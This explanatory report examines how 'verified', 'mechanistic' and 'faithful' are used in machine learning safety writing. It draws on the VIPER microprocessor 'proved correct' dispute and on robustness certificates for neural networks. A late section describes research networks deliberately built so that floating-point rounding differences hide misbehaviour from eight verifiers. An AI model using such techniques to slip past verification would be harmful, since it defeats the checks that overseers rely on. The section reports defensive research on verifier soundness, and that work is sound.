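# How the words "verified", "mechanistic" and "faithful" are used in machine learning safety papers

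## What the three words originally required

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Because there are no written rules to consult, safety researchers try to establish by other means whether such a program will behave acceptably, and interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside it. Papers in both fields often describe their results with technical terms from older disciplines, where work had to meet a particular condition before each term could be applied to it. "Verified" comes from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. "Mechanistic" comes from biology and neuroscience, and from the philosophers who study how those sciences explain things. "Faithful" comes from research on explanations of what automated systems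 do.

### Verified

In formal methods, verifying a program means proving mathematically that it meets a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. The proof also needs a description of how the program runs that is exact enough to reason about. This description is usually called a model of the system, and is unrelated to a trained model such as a language model. Formal verification is a proof that the model of the system meets the specification.

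A two-line program is enough to show the pieces. It takes a whole number x and computes its absolute value:

```
if x < 0, return -x
otherwise, return x
```

Suppose the specification requires the result r to be at least 0 and equal to either x or −x, and the model is ordinary arithmetic on whole numbers. The proof then has two cases. If x is below 0, the program returns −x, which is positive. Otherwise, it returns x, which is at least 0. These cases cover every whole number, so the property holds for all of them, including those never tested.

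The program can fail on a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, where they range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart in that range, and negating it on ordinary hardware gives the same negative number back. The program then returns a negative "absolute value", which violates the specification. The proof contains no mistake, but its model allows whole numbers of any size.

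The specification can also be incomplete. If the programmer had written down only the first half, that r is at least 0, a program that returns 0 for every input would satisfy the specification, and the proof would be valid. A program is verified only relative to a specification and a model, so a reader needs to know both to understand what the proof covers.

Most such proofs are too long for people to do by hand, so computer scientists write verifiers, which are programs that find or check them. A verifier is sound if it never confirms a false property, and complete if it can confirm every true one. For example, a verifier might track only the range in which each value lies. If x lies between 0 and 10, it computes that x − x lies between −10 and 10, because it does not record that both values are the same number. This verifier is incomplete because it cannot confirm that x − x is 0, but it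 is still sound because everything it does confirm is true.

A tool that runs the absolute-value program on a thousand random 32-bit inputs and reports success if none fails may be useful, but it is not a sound verifier. Its chance of hitting the one bad input is about one in 4.3 million, so it will almost always declare a false property true. Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem implies that, for programs in general, no verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete. People who want a proof give up completeness, because a proof requires soundness.

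### Mechanistic

Biologists spoke of mechanisms long before philosophers asked what the word meant. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, counted 597 uses in titles and abstracts of *Nature* and its sister journals between 1992 and 1997, and thought that nobody had yet analysed the idea adequately. On their account, a mechanism consists of entities and activities, organised so that together they produce regular changes from a starting condition to an end. When one neuron signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the second neuron and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while diffusing and binding are activities. If a scientist draws the process as A → B → C, she must be able to specify the activity each arrow stands for, or the explanation has a gap. On this view, neither a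 list of parts nor a table of inputs and outputs is enough to explain how something works.

*What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002) uses the idea of an intervention to distinguish a step that produces the next one from a step that merely comes before it. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm because low air pressure causes both. Intervening on the barometer means changing its reading in a way that could affect the storm only through the reading, for instance by setting the dial with a random number generator. The correlation between readings and storms would then disappear, so the reading does not produce the storm.

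Not every manipulation qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experiment in which a drug itself does nothing, but giving it to patients produces a placebo effect that helps them recover. Taking the drug is therefore correlated with recovery, even though the experimenter controls who takes it.

Woodward derived from this four necessary conditions for a model of a mechanism. The model must describe organised parts. The rule governing each part must continue to hold under at least some interventions. It must be possible in principle to change one part's rule without changing the others, which he called modularity. The model must also let its user work out how the overall output would vary if someone manipulated the parts.

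Woodward's biological example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes certain enzymes only when the sugar lactose is present. In the model of François Jacob and Jacques Monod, a repressor protein blocks the genes for the enzymes until a product of lactose disables it. The model predicts that a cell with a mutant gene that makes no repressor will produce the enzymes with or without lactose, and such cells do. A rival model in which lactose switches the genes on directly would predict something else. Woodward also used the example to argue against Machamer and his co-authors. Lactose brings about the enzymes by removing an obstacle, and it is hard to see which of the basic activities on their list covers that overall relationship.

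These conditions exclude many proposed mechanisms. Woodward doubted that psychologists' box-and-arrow diagrams describe genuine mechanisms, because psychologists seldom offer convincing evidence that the boxes can change independently of each other.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in an order that shows what such evidence has to do. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, set out three levels, the rungs of the causal ladder:

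- Association, $P(y \mid x)$: how probable is y, given that we observe x? For the barometer: how likely is a storm when the reading is low?
- Intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$: how probable is y if we set x ourselves? How likely is a storm if somebody pushes the needle down? The answer is "no more likely than usual", though the answer to the previous question was "very".
- Counterfactual, $P(y_x \mid x', y')$: given that x′ and y′ in fact happened, how probable is it that y would have happened had x been the case? Would yesterday's storm have come if the needle had stayed up?

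Researchers can use information from a higher rung to answer questions on a lower one, but not the reverse. A shop cannot work out from its sales records alone what will happen if it doubles its prices, however many records it has. A drug trial alone cannot show whether a particular patient who took the drug would have recovered without it. Showing that Woodward's conditions are met requires evidence from at least the second rung.

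Philosophers of science have not agreed on what a mechanism is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015, revised 2024) lists five rival definitions from 1996 to 2005, followed by a "minimal" one that many philosophers have since adopted. Under the minimal definition, a mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. This definition drops the requirement of regularity, to include mechanisms that work only once, and also drops Woodward's requirement of modularity.

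There are also disputes, mostly among philosophers, about whether the idea fits the brain at all. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* reviews several. Michael Silberstein argues that properties of whole brain networks constrain what the parts do, so taking the brain apart into localised components will not explain it. He also argues that stretching "mechanism" to cover such cases makes the word trivial. Lauren Ross points out that working biologists tend to use "mechanism" for machine-like systems described in fine detail, and "pathway" when they only want to show what connects to what. Mazviita Chirimuuta holds that some good explanations of neural circuits show why a computation is efficient without describing a mechanism. David Kaplan and Carl Craver reply that these are still mechanistic explanations, though abstract ones. Hochstein himself blames much of the quarrel on people confusing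 mechanisms in the world, models of them, and explanations that use those models.

The disagreement carries over to artificial neural networks. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study trained networks as life scientists study organisms, by breaking behaviour down into functions, locating these in the network and testing the result with systematic manipulations. Some researchers take "mechanistic" to mean only the division of a network into circuits, and so present their work as an alternative to the mechanistic approach. Kästner and Crook count some of that work as mechanistic. Anyone who complains that the word is now used too loosely therefore has to say which definition they are comparing it with. A mere correlation between a part and a behaviour would not satisfy any of the definitions above, but a finding could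 easily satisfy the minimal one and fail Woodward's.

### Faithful

A faithful explanation correctly describes how a model reached its output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

A bank might use a trained model that rejects loan applications mainly by postcode, but tell a rejected applicant that her income was too low for the sum she wanted. This explanation is plausible, because it is the sort of reason a loan officer would give, but it is false. A list of the weights that the model put on four hundred inputs, correct to six decimal places, could be entirely faithful and still convince nobody.

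Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. One can judge whether the income explanation is plausible by asking people. To test whether it is faithful, one can raise the applicant's income, leave her postcode unchanged, and see whether the decision changes. If no reasonable income changes the decision, the explanation was wrong, even if the loan officers found it plausible. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged language researchers in 2020 to keep the two properties separate.

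"Faithful" is the least exact of the three words. A verifier can check a proof line by line, and Woodward lists conditions for a mechanism. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did, but researchers usually don't know what the model did. They have to rely on indirect tests, and two reasonable tests may disagree.

### Drift

In this report, a word drifts when people begin to use it for work that does not meet a condition the word used to require. For example, "verified" would drift if papers began to apply it to programs that had only passed a thousand random tests.

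Drew McDermott complained about loose wording in AI research in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which appeared in a newsletter for AI researchers. He criticized programmers who name the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". According to the passage as it appears in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a web page that takes it from an essay by Melanie Mitchell, such a programmer is begging the question and may mislead many people, himself above all. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anybody that it implemented some part of understanding. Readers can test a paper the same way, by replacing "verified" or "mechanistic" with a meaningless label and checking what the experiments support without the word.

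Four decades later Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, sorted the misuse of language into three types.

Suggestive definitions give a new technical term an everyday meaning that nobody has argued for. McDermott's "UNDERSTAND" is an example. Lipton and Steinhardt add "curiosity", which names a training technique, and "reading comprehension", which names a task that amounts to accurate prediction on particular datasets.

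Overloading means using a term that has an exact technical meaning for something else. "Deconvolution" formally means reversing a mathematical operation called convolution. One early deep learning paper used the word correctly, but later papers extended it to a different operation that enlarges an image-like grid of numbers. Readers now have to check which operation the word refers to.

"Suitcase words" is Marvin Minsky's term for words that carry several meanings. "Interpretability" is one example. Two papers that appear to be discussing it with each other can mean different things by it.

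The two authors drew many examples from their own papers and from those of well-known researchers, and they say they are speculating when they call these habits a growing trend. They did not count how often the habits occur, so their examples show that the habits exist but not how common they are.

Their examples also help distinguish drift from ambiguity and error, which resemble it. "Generalization" is ambiguous because it can mean doing well on new examples of the same kind as the training data, or carrying over from one population to another. Both senses are in use, each with its own condition, so a careless reader may confuse them even though neither has changed. An example of error is the convergence proof in the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training networks, which later researchers showed to be wrong. The paper used "proof" in its full sense, so the mistake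 did not change the word's meaning.

An error can start a drift in meaning, though. "Covariate shift" is a change in the inputs a model receives while the rule linking inputs to correct answers stays fixed. An influential 2015 paper on batch normalization, a training technique, mistakenly described it as any change in the inputs. By 2018 that paper was the first Google Scholar result for the term, so newcomers would learn the wrong definition from it.

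Measuring any of this takes a large body of text and a way to tell what a word refers to in each paper. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, did this for "language model" using 7,650 papers from ten major conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2023. In each paper, they counted general mentions ("language model" and two common abbreviations) and mentions of 103 specific models, such as BERT and GPT-3. They used a language model to draft the list of names and checked it by hand.

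The share of papers that mention language models in general at least once rose from 35% to 84%. If nothing else had changed, the average number of these mentions per paper would have risen in proportion, from 4.3 to about 10. The counts followed that projection closely until the end of 2021, but by the last conference of 2023 the average was roughly 27, which is 168% above it. Mentions of specific models per paper did not grow as much, and they fell at some of the later conferences. Writers were drawing more conclusions about language models in general from about the same amount of discussion of specific ones.

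The language models that papers mentioned also changed. BERT and its descendants made up 55% of model mentions at one 2020 conference and 25% at its 2023 successor, while the GPT family rose from 5% to 30%. In about 80% of papers, a single family accounted for more than half of the model mentions, so "language models" often meant one family in practice.

This is good evidence that the things a word refers to can change within four years while the word stays the same. It is not yet evidence of drift, because a language model in the strict sense assigns probabilities to upcoming words, and GPT-3 fits that definition at least as well as BERT does. Zhu and Rzeszotarski deliberately used the broadest sense of the term and did not test papers against a narrower one. They suggest that others could trace "fairness" or "safety" in the same way. Counting would find the papers that use "verified", but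 someone would still have to check each one for a specification, a model and a proof.

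## The VIPER microprocessor and the meaning of "proved correct"

NASA commissioned a check of this kind on VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), a British microprocessor. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed it in the mid-1980s at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern. Companies then sold the chip as mathematically proved correct, and one of them sued the ministry, alleging that this claim was a misrepresentation.

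VIPER's designers wanted a processor for systems whose failure could kill people. Kershaw (1987), in *The VIPER Microprocessor*, wrote that computer control could in principle prevent many accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, but that computers were not yet reliable enough. Testing alone could not make them reliable enough, because even a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. Engineers often install critical parts in triplicate, but this does not protect against a design mistake that all three copies share.

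### Four descriptions of one chip

The team kept VIPER simple so that they could reason about it. It has few instructions, it does not allow interrupts (outside signals that make a processor break off and do something else), and it halts when it detects an error. A direct proof that the circuit carried out its instructions correctly was still beyond the methods of the 1980s, so the designers described the chip at four levels:

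- The top-level specification is a function. It takes the contents of the memory and of VIPER's registers (its small internal stores) and returns their contents after one instruction.
- The major-state machine breaks each instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory and doing arithmetic.
- The block model divides the chip into units and shows, partly in a diagram, what passes between them. One unit is the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), which adds and compares numbers.
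- The gate-level design gives the individual logic gates, in enough detail for manufacturers to make the chip.

If each description correctly implements the one above it, the gates implement the specification. In 1986 RSRE hired a group at Cambridge University to work on the upper levels, and Avra Cohn did the proofs. She used HOL, a program that builds a proof from elementary logical steps under human guidance. Cohn recalls in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that VIPER's designers initially took "verification" to mean a complete, formal proof in an explicit logic.

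### Which links had a proof

Only the link between the top-level specification and the major-state machine had a complete proof. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), Cullyer took three weeks to prove it on paper. The machine-checked version, which Cohn (1987) described in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor*, took six months and more than a million inference steps. While working on it, she found that Cullyer's proof could not have been right, because his major-state machine checked whether the previous instruction was legal when it should have checked the one it had just fetched. The chips were not built from that description, so they did not have this fault.

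Even the finished proof does not cover arithmetic and logic, which are most of what a processor is for. Both descriptions contain the same expression for the ALU, so Cohn could show that they agree without working out what the ALU does. She wrote that nobody could usefully call VIPER "verified" on that basis alone.

*Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988) gives part of a proof that the block model matches the top-level specification. Cohn first had to turn the designers' diagram and notes into logic, which took some guesswork. In her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines, derived plausible-looking results from the faulty version, and noticed the mistake only later, by chance inspection. From the corrected version she worked out what the block model does for every instruction. She did not prove that these results match the top-level specification, because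 money was short and HOL lacked the necessary theorems about strings of bits.

Addition illustrates what was missing. At the top level, VIPER lengthens each 32-bit number to 33 bits by copying its leading bit, adds the two, and keeps the lowest 32 bits of the sum. In the block model, it adds the original numbers and keeps the lowest 32 bits. The answers agree because the lengthening adds 0 or 2^32 to each number, which does not affect the lowest 32 bits of the sum. Other operations were harder to compare. VIPER's designers read the results and saw no obvious errors, but Cohn considered some of the additions, subtractions and comparisons "neither obviously correct nor incorrect".

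RSRE relied on simulation to check the gates against the block model. Pygott's method, "intelligent exhaustion", uses the fact that some inputs make others irrelevant. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test covers two cases. Such tests amount to a proof if together they cover every case. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), the review for NASA, found that RSRE had run more than 6,000 test patterns but had never proved that they covered every case.

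The method also fails on large arithmetic circuits. Checking the carry output of an adder for n-bit numbers takes on the order of 2^(n+2) patterns, which is 64 for 4 bits and about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore tested the 4-bit slices from which it built the ALU, and relied on ordinary engineering arguments that eight of them work correctly together. The simulations found errors in early designs that Pygott thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. In August 1989 RSRE rechecked a later version of the chip with a better tool and confirmed everything except some comparators with too many inputs to analyse.

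The chain had another gap in the middle. The simulations used a block model in a language called ELLA, while Cohn worked from a hand-translated version, and nobody had proved the two equivalent. *VIPER project*, a summary in NASA's archive, attributes most of the project's problems to such interfaces between formalisms.

None of this work covered resets or memory time-outs, because the top-level specification leaves them out. A proof against that specification therefore could not show that VIPER halts properly when its memory fails to respond, which is one of its main safety features. Brock and Hunt also pointed out that the specification never mentions signed numbers. A programmer could not use it to prove that a program for adding two signed integers returns their sum.

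### The advertisements and the lawsuit

Sellers described this much more simply. A December 1987 brochure from Charter Technologies, a small English firm, and a registration form for RSRE's VIPER symposium both advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another company claimed in an article that "the gate-level logic design has been proven to conform to this specification". Journalists went further. MacKenzie found that *New Scientist* had called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip" and *Electronics Weekly* had called it "failsafe".

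Cohn thought the claim about "the chip" might just be careless wording, since nobody can prove anything about a chip as such. The claim about the gates was worse, because she knew of no formal proof at or near that level. She said this claim could be called false, depending on what "proven" means. She warned that readers who took such statements as assurance that the design could not fail might cause a catastrophe.

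She also explained that any hardware proof relates two descriptions, one of what the designers intend and one of a physical device. Logic cannot show that either description is accurate, because the intentions are in the designers' heads and the device can only be observed and measured. She said she was not an expert in reliability, but guessed that this kind of correctness still contributed fairly little to the safety of real systems compared with things like staff training and mechanical parts.

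Brock and Hunt, who worked for Computational Logic, a firm in Austin, Texas, interviewed the designers in April 1989. They concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", although RSRE had verified it in the traditional engineering sense, by simulating it extensively and checking it informally. Cohn, who had worked under RSRE's contract, had reached much the same conclusion, and Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft of the review. Their agreement makes it less likely that Hunt, who had designed a verified processor of his own, was unfairly criticizing a rival.

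Charter took its licence in January 1988. RSRE received Cohn's critical report that May, but Charter said it did not see the report until mid-1989, according to a July 1990 *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. An Australian firm building a railway crossing system around VIPER was threatening to sue both Charter and the ministry. The ministry replied that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words".

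Charter sued the ministry in January 1991, and the ministry contested the claim. According to Hansard (1991), the official record, the minister Kenneth Carlisle told Parliament on 23 May that theoreticians were debating whether VIPER was "proved" in the formal sense, but that it "was verified by the best methods available". He also said that nobody had found an error in the design, and that the ministry did not use VIPER in any safety-critical system. Charter had collapsed by 24 June, when Hansard records a question about its liquidators, and no court ever heard the case.

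It is hard to know how much harm the wording did. MacKenzie attributes VIPER's poor sales partly to customers preferring familiar chips, even those with known bugs, and to VIPER being too simple and slow for many uses. The critics objected to claims of a proof that nobody had finished, but they did not say that the chips were faulty.

### Fetzer's objection

Cohn's point about physical devices also came up in a more general quarrel. In September 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published *Program Verification*, reprinted in 2001, in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine. He restated the argument the following March, and it runs roughly as follows:

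1. A proof that rests on logic alone is conclusive, but it can only be about abstract things, such as algorithms.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical system, and people can only learn the properties of physical systems from experience.
3. A proof about a running program therefore needs premises about the machine, which experience might overturn.
4. So verification cannot guarantee how any program will perform.

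Ten computer scientists replied in the same issue with *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), which called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that he had attacked a straw man, because verification researchers did not claim absolute guarantees and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. They cited Cohn's 1988 report on VIPER as a current technical reference. Fetzer answered that his target was the work of Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proofs. He also cited Cohn in support, though he admitted that she had signed another letter against him.

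Some people did overclaim, even if the ten were right about the research literature. Leslie Lamport, a verification researcher, recalls in a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor* that verification had quite a few naive proponents at the time. Nine months before Fetzer's article appeared, VIPER's advertisers had also promised a proof about "the chip" in brochures that customers read.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, gives a very short refutation of the sweeping claim that program verification is impossible. Any real program on any real machine meets a specification that is true whatever happens, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim, but it works because no physical event could violate such a specification, so it does not help someone who wants a guarantee that the brakes will come on. Fetzer himself later said that he had always accepted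 program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

A finished proof for VIPER would have shown that "if the chip behaves as the gate-level design describes, it carries out instructions as specified". Fetzer was right that logic cannot establish the "if" part, since a chip may wear out or leave the factory with a defect. Kershaw conceded this in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report. But the whole conditional is a mathematical statement, and Fetzer's argument gives no reason to doubt a proof of it. Such a proof is also useful, because an engineer who saw VIPER return a wrong sum could stop suspecting the logic of the design and look for a broken part or an inaccurate description of the chip.

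The argument applies equally to every chip and every neural network, since a deployed network is also a physical system. It would count against VIPER even if Cohn had completed every link, so it cannot explain what was wrong with the advertisements. Brock and Hunt mainly complained about missing links between descriptions, and logic could have helped with those.

### Formal proof and rigorous argument

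The parties also disagreed about what a proof is. In 1987 the sociologist MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted that a court might soon have to decide the question, and Charter's suit nearly forced one to. On the strict view, a proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a mechanical rule. After the suit collapsed, Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, defended VIPER by rejecting this definition. If only such sequences count, he argued, "most of mathematics is unproven and unprovable".

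Thomas was drawing on a 1979 argument by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining it to each other and using it in other work, and that nobody can do this with the long, unreadable output of a verifier. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, despised their paper but agreed that long formal proofs are unconvincing, and he wanted short ones that people could understand.

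Thomas was right about ordinary mathematics, but the advertisements did not meet informal standards either. An informal proof still has to cover every case, and nobody had shown that Pygott's test patterns did, or settled the doubtful additions and comparisons in the block model. Informal checking can also miss problems, as it did in Cullyer's paper proof, which passed until Cohn redid it by machine. RSRE had itself chosen the strict meaning at the start, and under that meaning the claim about the gates was false. On a looser reading, the claim is a case of drift, because "proven" had come to cover simulation.

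### Stating the scope of a proof

Cohn accepted the word "verified" but asked people who used it to say which descriptions the proof connects, which features it leaves out, and what it assumes about the starting state and normal operation. An accurate label for VIPER in 1989 might have read, "The major-state machine implements the instruction specification. The proof does not cover arithmetic, resets or time-outs."

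The Ministry of Defence drew a similar distinction in its interim standard for safety-critical software, issued in April 1991 while Charter's suit was still in progress. The standard separates "Formal Proof" from "Rigorous Argument", which it describes as no substitute for formal proof. MacKenzie lists further work from 1991 and 1993 on verifying VIPER's ALU.

Recent work on processors tends to state its scope early. *Comprehensive Formal Verification* (2025) concerns a processor with CHERI, a set of extensions that make hardware check how programs use memory. The paper names the exact criterion the processor must meet, provisionally "observational correctness", and contrasts its result with bounded properties. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, an announcement of a proof for a CHERI processor, explains to customers that a bounded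 proof explores only a limited stretch of a system's operation, while an unbounded one holds for every possible execution. It also advises them not to rely on any single verification technique.

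## Verified neural networks and the machines they run on

Cohn asked which descriptions the proof about VIPER connects. The same question applies to neural networks, where the proof is usually about a formula over real numbers, but the deployed network is a program that rounds its results.

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that alterations to an image that are too small to see can often change the classifier's answer. Most network verification therefore concerns robustness to small changes.

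### What a robustness certificate proves

For a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε, the property is:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon, \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

A robustness certificate is a proof of this statement for one x and one ε. The distance can be the largest change to any single input number, or the Euclidean distance. As with 32-bit addition, there are far too many inputs to test one by one. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are more than 10^374 possible images.

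A network with two inputs and two neurons shows how a verifier covers them all at once:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- s = h₁ − h₂

The network answers "yes" if s is above 0 and "no" otherwise. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and s is 0.8, so the answer is "yes". Now let each input change by up to 0.1, and compute the range of every value in turn:

- x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
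- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h₂.
- s lies between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

Since s cannot fall to 0, the answer is "yes" throughout the region. Researchers call this method interval bound propagation.

With ε = 0.25, the same steps put s between −0.2 and 1.5, so the verifier must return "unknown", although the network's answer still never changes. No input can make s equal −0.2, because that bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.35, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.85.

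A stronger verifier splits the problem into two cases. Where x₁ is at least x₂, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, and s simplifies to 2x₂, which is at least 0.3. Where x₁ is smaller, h₂ is 0 and s is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. Since s is positive in both cases, the certificate holds after all. But each neuron can double the number of cases. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them.

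An approach that takes less computation uses an upper limit on how much the score can change per unit of change in the input, called a Lipschitz constant, L. If s is greater than L × ε, no change of length ε can bring it down to 0. In the example, each of the two layers can stretch a distance by a factor of at most √2, so L is 2, and a score of 0.8 stays above 0 for every change with a Euclidean length below 0.4. Here, 0.4 is the exact limit. On ordinary trained networks, multiplying the layers' constants usually gives an L that is far too high, as Brau and colleagues explain, so researchers train special networks that keep it small.

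### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate applies to only one image, although a fast certifier can check each new input as it arrives. It also covers only changes up to a certain distance, and these distances are small. A common Euclidean distance for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, is 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Spread evenly over the image, that shifts each pixel by about 1% of the range. Rotating the digit slightly could change many pixels by much more.

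A certified answer may also be wrong, in which case the certificate proves that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the region. Certificates for wrong answers are common on hard tasks. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified 46.12% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Only 35.95% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one test image in ten had a certificate for a wrong answer.

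Researchers also verify other properties. One standard test uses ten properties for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. A network could satisfy every property checked and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The calculations above used exact arithmetic. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round the rest away. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits. Just above 2^53 it can store only even whole numbers, so 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that order matters:

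- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, computed from left to right, gives 0.
- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

A neuron may add hundreds of products. The order in which it adds them depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the machine processes together, and on parallel processors it can vary from run to run. Because the machine rounds as it adds, a different order can give a different sum. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the network's answer when its top two scores are nearly equal.

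A correct proof about the real-number formula can therefore fail to hold for the deployed network, just as the proof for the absolute-value program failed on 32-bit hardware. This gap is narrower than the one Fetzer described, because rounding follows published rules that a proof can take into account.

Researchers had already noticed that verifiers occasionally return wrong results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that someone could produce these errors systematically. They trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They ran the networks with five implementations of the same operation, some for ordinary processors and some for graphics processors. For each implementation, they found pairs of nearby images that the network classified differently, although MIPVerify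 had ruled this out. Jia and Rinard concluded that a verifier must model the rounding in both the network's calculations and its own, or at least allow for the worst case.

Some verifiers already allowed for rounding, but Szász and colleagues found that this was not enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if everything it confirms is true of the network computed in real numbers, even though the verifier itself rounds. They call it practically sound if everything it confirms is true of every output the deployed network can produce, given its hardware, precision and possible orders of operations.

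"No Soundness in the Real World" proves that a verifier can be theoretically sound, meaning that its guarantees hold for the network computed with real numbers, without being practically sound, meaning that they hold for the network as it runs on a machine. Computing the proof in exact arithmetic does not make a verifier practically sound, because the proof would still be about the real-number network. The paper also tests eight well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently in different computing environments. One network classified 98% of test images correctly at one precision and about 0.1% at another. All eight verifiers failed on at least two of the networks, so none was practically sound.

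These networks were malicious, so the experiment shows what an untrusted supplier could hide, not how often verification fails on ordinary networks. The test was also strict, because the verifiers had no information about where the networks would run, and one network that all eight verifiers missed never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tried. Szász and colleagues reply that a practically sound verifier should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to list all the orders of operations that a complex system might use. Their case does not depend on that network, since every verifier also missed the change in precision, which did alter the answers.

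They also proved that interval bounds are practically sound if the machine always performs its operations in one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. They did not build such a verifier, and they expect the problem to require a prohibitive amount of computation without strong assumptions like these.

### A certifier with its own proof

A verifier is also a program and may have bugs. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, and proved that it never certifies an output that is not robust. They chose the Lipschitz approach because it makes the certifier short, and the work of verifying the certifier does not grow with the network.

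They also found several flaws in an earlier certifier by Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson. One appears in a toy network with one input, two outputs and two weights of about ±1.2 × 10^−38. The difference between its outputs can change by at most 2.35 × 10^−38 per unit of input, but the earlier certifier rounded this bound, L, to 0. That made L × ε equal 0 for every distance ε, so the certifier certified all outputs as robust at every distance. But the network gives opposite answers for positive and negative inputs, so a tiny change near 0 can flip the answer.

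The Dafny certifier computed a bound of about 7.3 × 10^−12. This is about 10^26 times the true value, but an overestimate is safe because it only makes the certifier reject more inputs.

Another flaw was an ordinary bug. Tobler and colleagues altered an MNIST network to trigger it, and the earlier certifier certified 98.42% of test images as correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. They found changes within that distance that altered the network's classification for 8,682 of the certified images.

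The earlier method was also unsound by design. It estimated each layer's constant with an algorithm that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a number. The Dafny certifier uses an algorithm that approaches it from above. This made little difference on untampered networks. On MNIST, the share of images both classified correctly and certified was 95.40%, against 95.41% for the earlier certifier. The largest gap was 0.22 percentage points, on CIFAR-10. The earlier "certified" percentages were therefore nearly right but unproven. The sound bounds took 19 hours to compute for the CIFAR-10 network.

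The Dafny proof's specification describes a network that computes with real numbers, a limit its authors acknowledge. One of them, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found pairs of inputs that refute the verified certifier's certificates on all three of its original networks, though only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the usual distances, a search among ordinary images found no failures. When Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors larger, the search found counterexamples to 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 7.9% of those on CIFAR-10.

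A larger L would not fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds a separate term for it. If m is the lead of the winning score over a rival, the check becomes roughly

$$m > L\varepsilon + E$$

where E limits how far rounding can shift that lead anywhere in the region. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted.

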